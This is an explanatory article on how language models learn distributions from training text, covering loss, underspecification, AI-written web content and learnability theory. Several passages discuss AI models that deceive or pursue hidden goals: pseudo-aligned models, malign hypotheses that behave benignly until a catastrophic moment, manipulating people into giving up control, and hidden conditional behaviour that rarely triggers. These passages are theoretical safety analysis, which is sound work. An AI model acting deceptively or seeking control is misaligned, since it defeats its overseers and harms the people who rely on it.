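# Which distribution does a language model learn? Why training text fits many sources and whether a capable model learns human writing

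## What does a language model learn from its training text?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train the network on a very large collection of writing, and it picks up grammar, facts and considerable skill at reasoning. Because the collection is finite, more than one assignment of probabilities fits it. The developers usually have a particular one in mind, such as one that matches how likely a human writer would be to continue the text in each way. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether training produces the intended assignment, and about how much harm could follow if it produces a different one.

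### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. For example, "fearsome" might split into "fears" and "ome" (Calvin University course notes). The network uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

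To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. With "all" added, the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The two-word continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication covers a text of any length:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

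The vertical bar means "given". A network that predicts one token at a time therefore assigns a probability to every possible document, so it defines a probability distribution over documents. Softmax never returns exactly zero, and the network computes next-token probabilities for any context, including contexts that no person has ever written.

In training, the network receives real text and predicts the next token at each position. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers, also called parameters) in small, repeated steps to make the actual next token more probable. Training uses huge amounts of text. Jurafsky and Martin put C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, at 156 billion tokens, and Dolma, a broader public collection, at three trillion.

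### Cross-entropy loss

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303 nats. The loss on a whole text is the average over its positions.

That average cannot fall to zero, because human writers have choices. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out the usual way of splitting it, which treats human writing as a source that gives each next word some probability of its own:

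expected loss = entropy of the source + KL divergence from source to model

Entropy is the average of −log(source probability), and it measures the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(source probability ÷ model probability). It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions agree on everything the source produces. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes it as the expected number of extra bits needed to encode events from one distribution with a code built for another.

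Suppose half of all writers who begin "She poured the" continue with "tea" and half with "coffee", but a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1.

- Loss: −0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1 = 1.204 nats
- Entropy: −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats
- KL divergence: 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 0.511 nats

A better model could eliminate the divergence of 0.511, but the 0.693 would remain because it is the entropy of the source. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. It is 0.368 if the average is weighted by the model's probabilities instead of the source's. Training always averages over what the source produces, so the model's predictions in contexts that the source never produces don't affect the loss.

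*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) restates the well-known result that the true next-word distribution gives the lowest possible expected loss. It adds that real models cannot reach this minimum because data, optimisation and the network's expressive power are all limited.

Developers also can't directly measure how far a model's loss is above the entropy of its source. A corpus records which word came next, but not how many others would have fit equally well, so Arora and Goyal point out that separating entropy from divergence requires human judges. Researchers estimate the split indirectly, from how loss falls as models grow. For Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained in 2022, the fitted formula for loss is 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Arora and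 Goyal interpret the 1.61 as the entropy of language. At 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms add only about 0.25, so if 1.61 is the entropy, most of the loss is uncertainty that no training could remove. This interpretation assumes that a model would learn the source perfectly if its size and training data both grew without limit.

### Training set, source, model and output

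People often say "the distribution" without specifying which one. A training set is a finite list of texts. The source distribution describes, in probabilities, the process assumed to have produced those texts, and developers know it only through its samples. The learned distribution is what the network computes after training. Users read samples from the learned distribution, often after some adjustment.

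In the tea and coffee case, the share of "tea" can differ between the source, the training set and the model's output. If the training set has ten sentences that begin "She poured the", nine may continue with "tea" and one with "coffee" even though the source produces the two words equally often. Such a source gives that result about once in a hundred tries. A model that fits the ten sentences as closely as possible gives "tea" a probability of 0.9. Many operators also lower the temperature, which makes the most likely word even more likely to be sampled. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "tea" rises from 0.9 to about 0.99.

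*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) also distinguishes between the source that the data came from and the target that somebody wants. It mentions the finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A model can match the source very well and still describe bananas incorrectly. Deciding what counts as the source also requires a choice, and contributors to the forum thread *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* could not agree on what OpenAI had trained its 2020 model to predict.

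### Held-out testing

On the ten training sentences, the model that gives "tea" 0.9 has a loss of 0.325 nats, and a model with the correct even split has a loss of 0.693. On new text from the same source, the first model's loss is 1.204 and the second's is still 0.693. A model's fit to the training text is therefore a poor measure of what it has learned, and the standard remedy is to keep some text out of training and compute the loss on that. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt calls this split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

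Testing on held-out text works only if the test texts are independent draws from the same source as the training texts and have not influenced the model. Competitions weaken the second condition because entrants submit repeatedly and adjust their models to the scores, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains. Language models have a more direct version of this problem. Developers take training text from the web, where test questions also appear, and a model that has trained on the questions will get a score that overstates its ability.

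Where both assumptions hold, a good score is strong evidence about average performance on further text from the same source, but no evidence about text from anywhere else. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes sets of networks trained for medical imaging, language processing and other uses. Within each set, the networks differed only in arbitrary details such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. Networks with equivalent held-out scores behaved differently in stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe for particular weaknesses. Those networks were far smaller than today's language models, but the limitation is in the held-out test, so making the models larger does not remove it.

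*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) applies the point to language models. Two models can have identical test loss, even the lowest possible, and still complete a prompt quite differently if the source would never have produced that prompt. The same is largely true of prompts that the source produces very rarely, since they barely affect the average loss. Developers write special tests for unusual prompts, but only for the ones they think of.

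### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is a rule for weighing rival hypotheses against data. Each hypothesis starts with a weight, its prior. After each observation, the rule multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The results are the posterior weights.

One hypothesis about the poured drink is that writers choose "tea" half the time, and another is that they choose it nine times in ten. Each starts with a probability of 0.5. The next sentence has "tea", so the products are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which rescale to 0.36 and 0.64. The sentence after that has "coffee", which changes the probabilities to 0.74 for the first hypothesis and 0.26 for the second. The probabilities changed because the two hypotheses assigned different probabilities to the same words. If they had assigned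 the same probability to every word so far, their ratio would still be the one set by the prior, however many sentences arrived.

Theorists use the Bayesian rule as a model of training because it is much easier to analyse, although neural networks do not literally train this way. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to regions of a network's possible weights. With n samples, the posterior probability of each setting of the weights is proportional to its prior times exp(−n × loss), so the data do not change the relative probability of two settings with the same loss. The researchers also warn that gradient descent need not end up at settings with high posterior probability.

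### Base models and post-training

A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token, so it continues documents. If the text it receives is a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if the document were an exam paper.

Developers turn a language model into an assistant through further training, usually called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue to train the model with cross-entropy loss, but on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people compare pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning or a similar method makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. The resulting model still predicts tokens. A chat is a document with markers for each speaker's turn, and the model writes the assistant's part.

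The distribution that developers want changes between stages of training. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a coin biased towards heads. Pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next token, aims at the way people write about coins, including any habit of writing "heads" more often than coins land that way. Someone who asks for the odds wants the coin's actual bias, while someone who asks for a best guess wants "heads" every time, because always naming the likelier side gives the most correct answers. Instruction tuning aims at the distribution of helpful responses. Training on reward alone would push all the probability onto the single best-scoring response, and developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. After these later stages, a probability of 0.9 from an assistant is no longer an estimate of how often a human writer would choose the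 word.

### The problem

Developers may intend a base model to learn the distribution of human writing, and an assistant to learn the conduct of a helpful and honest adviser. In both cases they have a finite set of examples, and the loss depends only on those examples. Other distributions fit the same examples about as well but differ from the intended one on inputs the examples don't cover.

Many of the differences would be trivial, such as an odd turn of phrase in a dialect that the corpus barely covers. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that many sets of training data may admit solutions that are simpler than the intended one and dangerous, and that ordinary testing cannot rule these out. *Distributional shifts*, a forum discussion of an idealised Bayesian learner, describes an extreme version, in which a malign hypothesis gives the same answers as a benign one until a wrong answer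 would be catastrophic. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither establishes how likely a real network is to learn such a thing. However likely that is, the training text still fits many distributions, of which the designers want only one, and some of the others may be disastrous.

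## Which distribution do the designers want the model to learn?

The distribution that designers want a base model to learn could naturally be called "human writing", but that phrase doesn't specify which people, which year, or whether the model should match the texts people wrote or the texts they would write in a new situation. Most users also care more about getting correct answers than about how accurately the model represents human writing. Someone has to specify the intended distribution before anyone can tell whether a model has learned a different one.

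### GPT-3's base objective

The disagreement over what OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. It began when someone asked what pseudo-alignment would look like in GPT-3. Forum members call a model pseudo-aligned if it does well during training on the base objective, which is whatever training optimises, but pursues something else. The difference may show only in other situations, so recognising pseudo-alignment in GPT-3 requires a way to judge, by the base objective, how it responds to a prompt from outside its training data.

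The question listed four possible base objectives:

- Predict the next word.
- Predict the next word of typical internet text from 2019.
- Predict the next word of a text drawn at random from D, the dataset OpenAI used for GPT-3, with the weights OpenAI gave to its parts.
- Predict the next word of a text drawn only from the parts of D that GPT-3 actually received in training.

"Predict the next word" doesn't specify a source of text, and the right prediction depends on the source. For example, the probabilities for the word after "She poured the" differ between bar reviews and Victorian novels. "Typical internet text from 2019" does specify a source, which includes many documents that OpenAI never collected, but people can disagree about what is typical. Drawing text from D is closer to what OpenAI did, and drawing only the texts used in training is closer still.

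That accuracy has a cost. In a finite collection, the probability of a next word is a ratio of weighted counts:

P(word | context) = count of the context followed by the word ÷ count of the context

If the context never occurs in the collection, both counts are zero and the ratio is undefined. D therefore contains no right answer for what follows a new sentence that someone types into GPT-3. GPT-3 cannot be wrong on such a prompt, so pseudo-alignment on new prompts is impossible by definition. If we count only the texts that GPT-3 received, most held-out text from D has no right answer either, and a model that had memorised its training text would count as perfect.

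One reply accepted this result and endorsed drawing from D. It added that there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on text it never trained on, only about what signal it would have received if the text had been in the data. But that signal depends on which word comes next in the added text, so it again raises the question of who is supposed to have written the text.

Another reply proposed asking for a "training story" instead of the base objective, which it called the wrong thing to ask about. The story's two parts are the training goal, which is the kind of model the developers want, and the training rationale, which is their reason to expect training to produce that model and not something else, such as a deceptive model. The intended distribution is then part of the training goal, and the developers have to state it because neither D nor the loss specifies it. This approach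 doesn't make the distribution any easier to state, but it keeps people from substituting a description of what OpenAI did for a description of what it wanted.

### Source, target and response

Wagner and Abend's three answers about the biased coin correspond to three aims that developers could write into such a goal. They call these aims source estimation, target estimation and response prediction. In target estimation, the data may reflect the wanted distribution only in a biased or corrupted form. Response prediction returns the single output with the smallest expected error.

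Suppose a model is given the prompt "The biopsy result came back, and it was". Suppose also that one biopsy in five finds cancer and that patients with cancer are six times as likely as the others to write about their result online. Out of 100 patients, the 20 with cancer then write 120 posts for every 80 posts from the rest, so 60% of the posts report cancer. The table gives the probabilities each aim calls for, their average loss on the posts, and how often a word drawn from them would match a patient's actual result.

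| Aim | "cancer" | "benign" | Loss on the posts | Right about patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source estimation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.673 nats | 44% |
| Target estimation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.055 nats | 68% |
| Response prediction | 0 | 1 | infinite | 80% |

Training on the posts pushes a model towards 0.6, which is the worst of the three for a patient who wants to know her chances. A model could recover the medical figure by dividing the odds in the posts, 1.5 to 1, by six. That gives odds of 0.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.2. But the model would have to learn the factor of six from something other than the posts. Always answering "benign" would be right most often but useless to a doctor.

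Another of Wagner and Abend's examples is the question "Is Earth flat or round?" They put the source answer at about 80% "round", 10% "flat" and 10% "not sure", based on a 2022 survey of American adults. A model that matched these figures would say the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten, perhaps with complete confidence. That might suit a novelist who wants a cast of ordinary people, but it would not suit a pupil who wants help with homework.

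A small change in a prompt's wording can change which distribution the designers want. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good source estimator gives "are" a probability that matches how often writers use it there. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next in that sentence, a good respondent should say "are" nearly every time, provided "are" is the most common continuation. An earlier study treated the difference between these two results as a defect in language models. Wagner and Abend reply that an ideal model would show the same difference. They also assume that pretraining aims at one persistent distribution of language, which they admit is probably an oversimplification.

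### Predictors and imitators

Developers who settle on source estimation want the model to match human writing as closely as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that such a model could still be more capable than the people who wrote the text. In his terms, GPT models are predictors, not imitators.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever writes the line "8,633, 89, 97" can start from 89 and 97 and multiply. A model predicts the line from left to right, so it has to find the factors from 8,633. The source distribution puts nearly all of its probability on the correct factors. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplying is still easy, but no known method can factor the product on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time. Ordinary text can also be harder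 to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and predicting it may require more knowledge of the subject than the researchers had beforehand. An essayist may spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. A model also has to work out which mistakes a person will make, even though the person can make them without effort.

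These examples show that "human writing" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean the source distribution, which reflects everything that writers knew and did, including what they left off the page, or it can mean the distribution of what a person would write if given the same opening words. A person who saw only "8,633" would often fail to continue the line correctly. A model with zero KL divergence from the source would therefore need abilities that no human writer has. A model that continued text as such a person would have a higher loss.

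Yudkowsky also concluded that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking like people. In a reply on the forum, a critic agreed that the task has no ceiling at human ability but rejected this second conclusion. The critic argued that human brains also predict, and that the physicists who found the Higgs boson needed a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. With unlimited resources, predicting the senses is as open-ended as predicting the internet. But real systems have limited resources, so what matters is how they use them, and we can learn little about that from the behaviour that would minimise the loss. Similarly, some people try to predict lottery numbers, but we can't learn much about human minds by imagining one that succeeds.

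Human mistakes fit this reply well, because reproducing the process that causes a systematic error is often the easiest way to predict it, while random errors are not worth the effort of predicting. A network of limited size could therefore end up predicting people partly by imitating them. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the idea that human ability sets a ceiling for the model, and he agreed that prediction is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve. The reply doesn't undermine his argument against that ceiling. But examples about factoring numbers can't show how a trained network arrives at its predictions, which depends on the network itself.

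Another commenter thought that excellent prediction might even be reassuring. A model that wrote text to manipulate people into giving up control would be making a prediction error, because nobody whose writing it learned from would have produced such text. The commenter noted an exception for a model that expects its own output to appear in the training data.

### How much web text AI writes

AI output is now a substantial part of the web. Researchers usually measure it in Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of public web pages about once a month and supplies much of the text that developers train language models on. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and estimated that AI wrote or edited text on about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot, compared with almost none before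 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

Estimates for different groups of pages vary widely around the average. The estimate is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% for .com addresses and 5.8% for .gov addresses. For the few hundred most heavily linked domains, it is 11.6%.

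Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, where they ran a detector on random samples of English pages. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT, and among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. But according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and they are not a random subset.

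Other researchers have looked only at new text. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled English pages from the Internet Archive for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) and found that AI had written or helped to write roughly 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports on the firm Graphite's study of 55,400 English articles and listicles. Graphite found that the share of new articles written mainly by AI reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near half since early 2025.

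### How far to trust the detectors

All these figures depend on detectors, programs that use wording and sentence structure to classify text as AI-written or human-written. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. Visokay and colleagues relied mainly on Open Pangram, which Bestvater and colleagues also used. On a standard benchmark, it caught 72% of fully AI-written texts in English and 36% in other languages. To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran it on pages from before 2022, when AI had written very little of the web. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates caused them.

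If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If the detector also catches 72% of AI-written pages, and it flags 10% of a sample, then about 13% of the sample is AI-written. This is far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. For detector errors alone to explain the gap, Open Pangram would have to catch only about 28% of AI-written pages in the Pew sample. The two groups also used different thresholds, and Pew gave the detector the full body text of each page, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages where it had less than 500 characters. These choices may explain some of the gap.

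Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate correction and report a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for all pages. That range is probably too narrow, because it depends on how well detection rates from benchmarks carry over to web pages, and some of the benchmark texts come from 2023 models. Their second detector, Binoculars, was barely better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram. Pew also compared Open Pangram with a commercial detector from the same company. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but both classify most pages as human. Their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61 out of 1. All of these datasets show the steep rise since 2022, but estimates of the present level could be off by a factor of two or more.

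### Web text and human text

In 2019, "text found on the web" and "text by humans" were nearly the same thing, so a developer had little need to choose between them. Now the web is a mixture:

P_web(next word | context) = (1 − a) × P_human(next word | context) + a × P_AI(next word | context)

Suppose people follow "She poured the" with "tea" half the time, AI systems do so 90% of the time, and a, the AI-written share of documents that contain the phrase, is 24%. The web's probability for "tea" is then 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.9, or about 0.60. A model that learned the human figure of 0.5 would have a higher loss on this data than one that learned 0.60, so training would push the model toward 0.60, even though 0.5 matches human writing better.

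The value of a also changes as a text goes on. Once "tea" has appeared, the probability that AI wrote the document rises from 0.24 to 0.36. A model can therefore predict web text better by inferring whether the author is a person or an AI and continuing accordingly. This matters a great deal if the AI author it infers is malign.

AI text differs from human text in measurable ways, so mixing the two changes the distribution. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written or AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites, and scored about twice as high on average for positive sentiment. They found no significant evidence that the web becomes less accurate or more uniform in style as AI text spreads, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed it does.

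Developers who want a model to learn human writing can train on older snapshots, which leave out recent text, or they can filter out AI text. Filtering with current open detectors still leaves some behind. If a developer removed every page that Open Pangram flagged from a collection that was 32.8% AI-written, and the detector caught 72% of the AI-written pages and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the rest, about one in eight of the remaining pages would still be AI-written. Developers also choose and weight their data, so the share of AI text in a training set can differ from the share in a snapshot.

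Even a perfect detector would leave some texts hard to classify. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* is a forum essay about how far language models take the future into account. According to its closing note, a human had the ideas, GPT-4 wrote most of the text, and the human selected and edited the passages and endorsed the result. Designers who want a model of human writing have to decide whether that essay counts as human writing.

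### Training on a model's own output

The same essay describes training on human text as "consequence-blind". The text is fixed before the model makes any prediction, so training doesn't reward predictions for steering later text in a convenient direction.

A comment below the essay illustrates this with a toy case. Each text has two parts. If the first is 0, the second is always 0, and if the first is 1, the second is hard to predict. A system that could choose its own texts would make them easy to predict by always starting with 0. Training on stored text doesn't reward this. If half of the stored texts start with 1, a model that raises its probability for 0 from 0.5 to 0.9 increases its average loss on the first part from 0.693 to 1.204 nats. Its loss on the second part doesn't fall, because training supplies the actual first part, not the model's guess.

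According to the essay, a system of this kind has no reason to seek power or pretend to behave well as a means to a later goal. It could still write the words of a character who does both, and training might produce a model that considers the effects of its outputs even though its training objective does not account for them.

The argument assumes that the training data do not depend on the model's outputs. This assumption fails once people publish those outputs and developers collect them. Suppose people follow "She poured the" with "tea" 60% of the time and with one other word the rest of the time, and a first model learns this exactly. Its operators run it at a temperature of 0.5, so it writes "tea" 69% of the time. If half of the next training set comes from people and half from this model, the second model learns a share of 65%. After many rounds, the learned share settles at 75%, and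 the published AI text has "tea" 90% of the time. The models' outputs have moved the distribution that later models learn, although human habits have not changed. If AI wrote all of the new text and operators left the temperature at 1, each model would learn the previous model's share, whatever it was, and the data would no longer favour the human figure.

Real training is less tidy than this. Many companies' models contribute text to the web, old human text remains available, and the stored text doesn't change within a single training run. The influence passes from one generation of models to the next, and the essay concludes that its effect on what models learn is unclear both in theory and in practice. Dolezal and colleagues raise a related worry about model collapse, in which models deteriorate after repeated training on AI output. They add that nobody yet knows whether collapse happens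 only when a line of models trains on its own text or also when many different models train on one another's.

Even if the designers removed every AI-written page from the training set, the model would still take its own output as input when it generates an answer. After a few hundred words, it is continuing a text that no human wrote.

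## Why does the training set not determine which distribution is learned?

Suppose the designers want the model to learn the distribution of human writing, P, and their training set contains no AI text. The training set still fits many other distributions, and it is easy to construct one.

### A difference of one document in a trillion

Let Q be a distribution that agrees with P except in a set of rare contexts. A random human document has a one in a trillion chance of containing one of them. In these contexts, Q makes whatever a person would write next a million times less likely than P does, and gives nearly all of the probability to something else.

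Developers then train on ten billion documents. At a thousand tokens each, that is ten trillion tokens, more than three times the size of Dolma. The chance that none of the documents contains one of the contexts is

(1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹⁰) ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99

So in 99 cases out of 100, P and Q give the training set exactly the same probability. Their losses are then equal, and a Bayesian learner's odds between them don't change. Held-out text is also unlikely to distinguish them, because the chance that a million held-out documents include a context where they differ is about one in a million.

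Averaged over everything people write, Q does have a slightly higher loss:

10⁻¹² × ln(10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per document

The estimated gap between Chinchilla's loss and the entropy of language was about 0.25 nats per token, or 250 nats over a thousand tokens, which is about 18 trillion times the gap between Q and P. Real models therefore depart from P far more than Q does, and most of their errors are harmless. The loss reflects how often and how far a model departs from P, but not what it writes when it does.

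A single relevant document would be enough to distinguish P from Q. Its human continuation is a million times more probable under P, so a learner that had given P and Q equal weight would then give Q a weight of about one in a million. But only about one document in 10¹² is relevant. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, a tester would need about ln 20 × 10¹², or 3 × 10¹², clean samples (documents drawn independently from P). That is 300 times the size of the training set.

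A tester who knew which contexts to try would need only one prompt. But Q is one of many alternatives. If we divided human writing into a trillion equally common kinds of document and constructed a separate Q for each, ten billion documents could rule out at most ten billion of these alternatives, leaving at least 99% of them.

All of this assumes that the contexts are as rare in use as in training, but users' prompts follow a different distribution from web pages. A context might involve a software tool that hardly anyone had written about when the developers collected their data but that millions use a year later. If the contexts' frequency rises to one in a million prompts, a service that handles a billion prompts a day will receive them a thousand times a day, even though their expected number in the whole training set was 0.01.

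This example shows that Q is possible, but not that a network would learn it. Q is P plus an exception, so a learner biased towards simple solutions may never learn it, although researchers have deliberately trained models with hidden conditional behaviour of this kind. More documents would also eventually distinguish P from Q. Two other obstacles remain however many documents the developers collect. Some inputs never come from the source, and some patterns are too hard to compute.

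### Off-support inputs

A finite dataset such as GPT-3's doesn't determine what should follow a prompt that it doesn't contain. If the source of the text gives a context a probability of zero, neither an infinite sample nor a perfect loss would determine what should follow it, because the source itself doesn't define this.

Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny artificial language. Its strings, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. No string can begin with abaa, because that breaks the second rule, but a trained network will still continue abaa when given it as a prompt. It might add bb, which makes the numbers equal, or it might not.

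The researchers trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on samples from this language. They then gave it eight-letter prompts that no string in the language could begin with. It completed them with equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds, while an untrained network never did. They trained two more models with an extra loss term, which used helpful data for one model and poisoned data for the other. All three reached the same minimal test loss but followed the equal-numbers rule at very different rates. Since the test loss doesn't depend on these completions, the 43.7% must come from the inductive bias of the network and its training method.

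If the source gives every possible text some probability, P alone has the lowest expected loss. Even this may not help much in practice. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a distribution can come arbitrarily close to that loss and still fail at in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt. They start with an idealised source that has this ability and choose any tolerance, however small. Once prompts are long enough, they can construct a distribution whose KL divergence from the source is within the tolerance but which gives the wrong answer. This is possible because any particular long prompt is so improbable that errors on it barely affect the divergence.

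Human writing may well give every text some probability, since someone could type almost anything. In that case no inputs are off-support, though some are extremely rare. But testing a context with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ at the same confidence as before would take 3 × 10³⁰ documents, so the difference between off-support and extremely rare doesn't matter in practice.

Researchers had met a version of this problem before they studied it in large language models, and in 2020 D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports a similar effect in language modelling on artificial text. Because the researchers knew the text's probabilities, they could subtract the entropy from the loss and confirm that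 the KL divergence had levelled off. Larger models still did better on other tasks, although their pre-training loss was no lower.

### Patterns that are too hard to compute

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. The generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different outputs, a tiny fraction of the strings of that length. If each seed gives a different output, the source has an entropy of 256 bits. A model that treats every bit as a coin flip has a loss of a million bits, so its KL divergence from the source is 999,744 bits.

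Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proved that an efficient model cannot do noticeably better than coin flips on such a source. If it fits the generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution does, it must itself be almost exactly uniform. The proof compares the model's loss on a string x with the loss from coin flips:

f(x) = log₂(1 ÷ model's probability of x) − length of x

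The average of f over uniformly random strings is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model, so it is never negative. Its average over the generator's output is the model's loss minus the loss from coin flips, and by assumption this is at most zero. If the two averages differed noticeably, anyone could tell the generator's output from random bits by computing f, and the generator would not be pseudorandom. The averages must therefore be nearly equal, and since zero lies between them, both are almost zero.

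The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved, although much of cryptography relies on it. It also assumes that the model can compute its probabilities efficiently and gives no string an extremely small probability. Softmax meets the last condition as long as the network's scores stay within bounds, and a slightly weaker version of the theorem holds without that condition. The theorem applies to a training set of any size, because no efficient model matches this source, however many samples are available.

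In other cases a good model exists but efficient training cannot find it. Fortnow gives the example of a cipher such as AES, which scrambles a message with a secret key. If each document contains a scrambled message followed by the original, a network with the key in its weights could predict the original. But learning the key from the documents would mean breaking the cipher. Yudkowsky's web page of prime factors, with primes of several hundred digits, poses a similar difficulty.

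A computational limit of this kind makes the learned distribution differ from the source fairly predictably, because the best efficient model spreads its probability over the possibilities it cannot tell apart. Fortnow considers this a strength because it lets models represent complicated processes as random. The limit gives us a reason to expect a model to guess where the source is certain, but no particular reason to expect a sudden exception like the one in Q.

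### Identifying a language from examples

In 1967 Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify an unknown language from examples of its strings. In his setting, a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The learner has a list of candidate languages and guesses one after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Gold proved that no learner can do this in general, even for quite simple families of languages.

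Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain the result with sets of integers instead of strings. In a simplified version, one candidate set contains all the integers, and each of the others contains every integer from some starting point upwards. An adversary chooses a candidate and lists all its members in any order.

The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and keeps counting until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". It then lists −1 and counts upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then lists −2, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, the adversary counts upwards forever, and the learner has failed to identify that language. Otherwise, the full list contains every integer, and the learner has been wrong infinitely many times.

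The adversary wins because the learner sees only examples that are in the language, never examples marked as outside it. If the list of candidate languages is finite, the learner can eventually identify the right one, but no fixed number of examples is always enough. For example, if the candidates are "all strings" and "strings of even length", the learner can guess the second until a string of odd length arrives, but it cannot know how long to wait. Developers choosing between P and Q are in much the same position.

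Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can generate new valid strings even if it can never identify the language. In their full version of the game, the candidates include sequences with any fixed step, such as every third number. The examples 3 and 9 do not determine the step or the starting point, but 15 is a safe output because it belongs to every candidate that contains both numbers. The general theorem covers any countable list of infinite languages, provided the algorithm can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. After finitely many examples, the algorithm outputs only members of the true language that the adversary has not yet listed, though it cannot determine when it has reached this point.

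A learner may also end up using only a narrow part of the language. In the integer game, it can stay safe by always naming a number larger than any so far, but then it will never produce the negative numbers that it hasn't received. If it sometimes outputs −1,000, it will be right if the language is all the integers but wrong if the language starts at 0. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that, for most collections of languages, a large class of models that includes next-token predictors cannot have both validity and breadth. To have both, a model's possible outputs would have to include all the unseen strings of the language and nothing outside it as the training set grows.

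Negative examples change the result. If a learner that has received 0 is then told that −1 is not in the language, only "from 0 upwards" is left. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with both positive and negative examples, a learner can achieve validity and breadth for any countable collection. They suggest that post-training feedback, which marks some responses as bad, may supply the negative examples that pretraining lacks.

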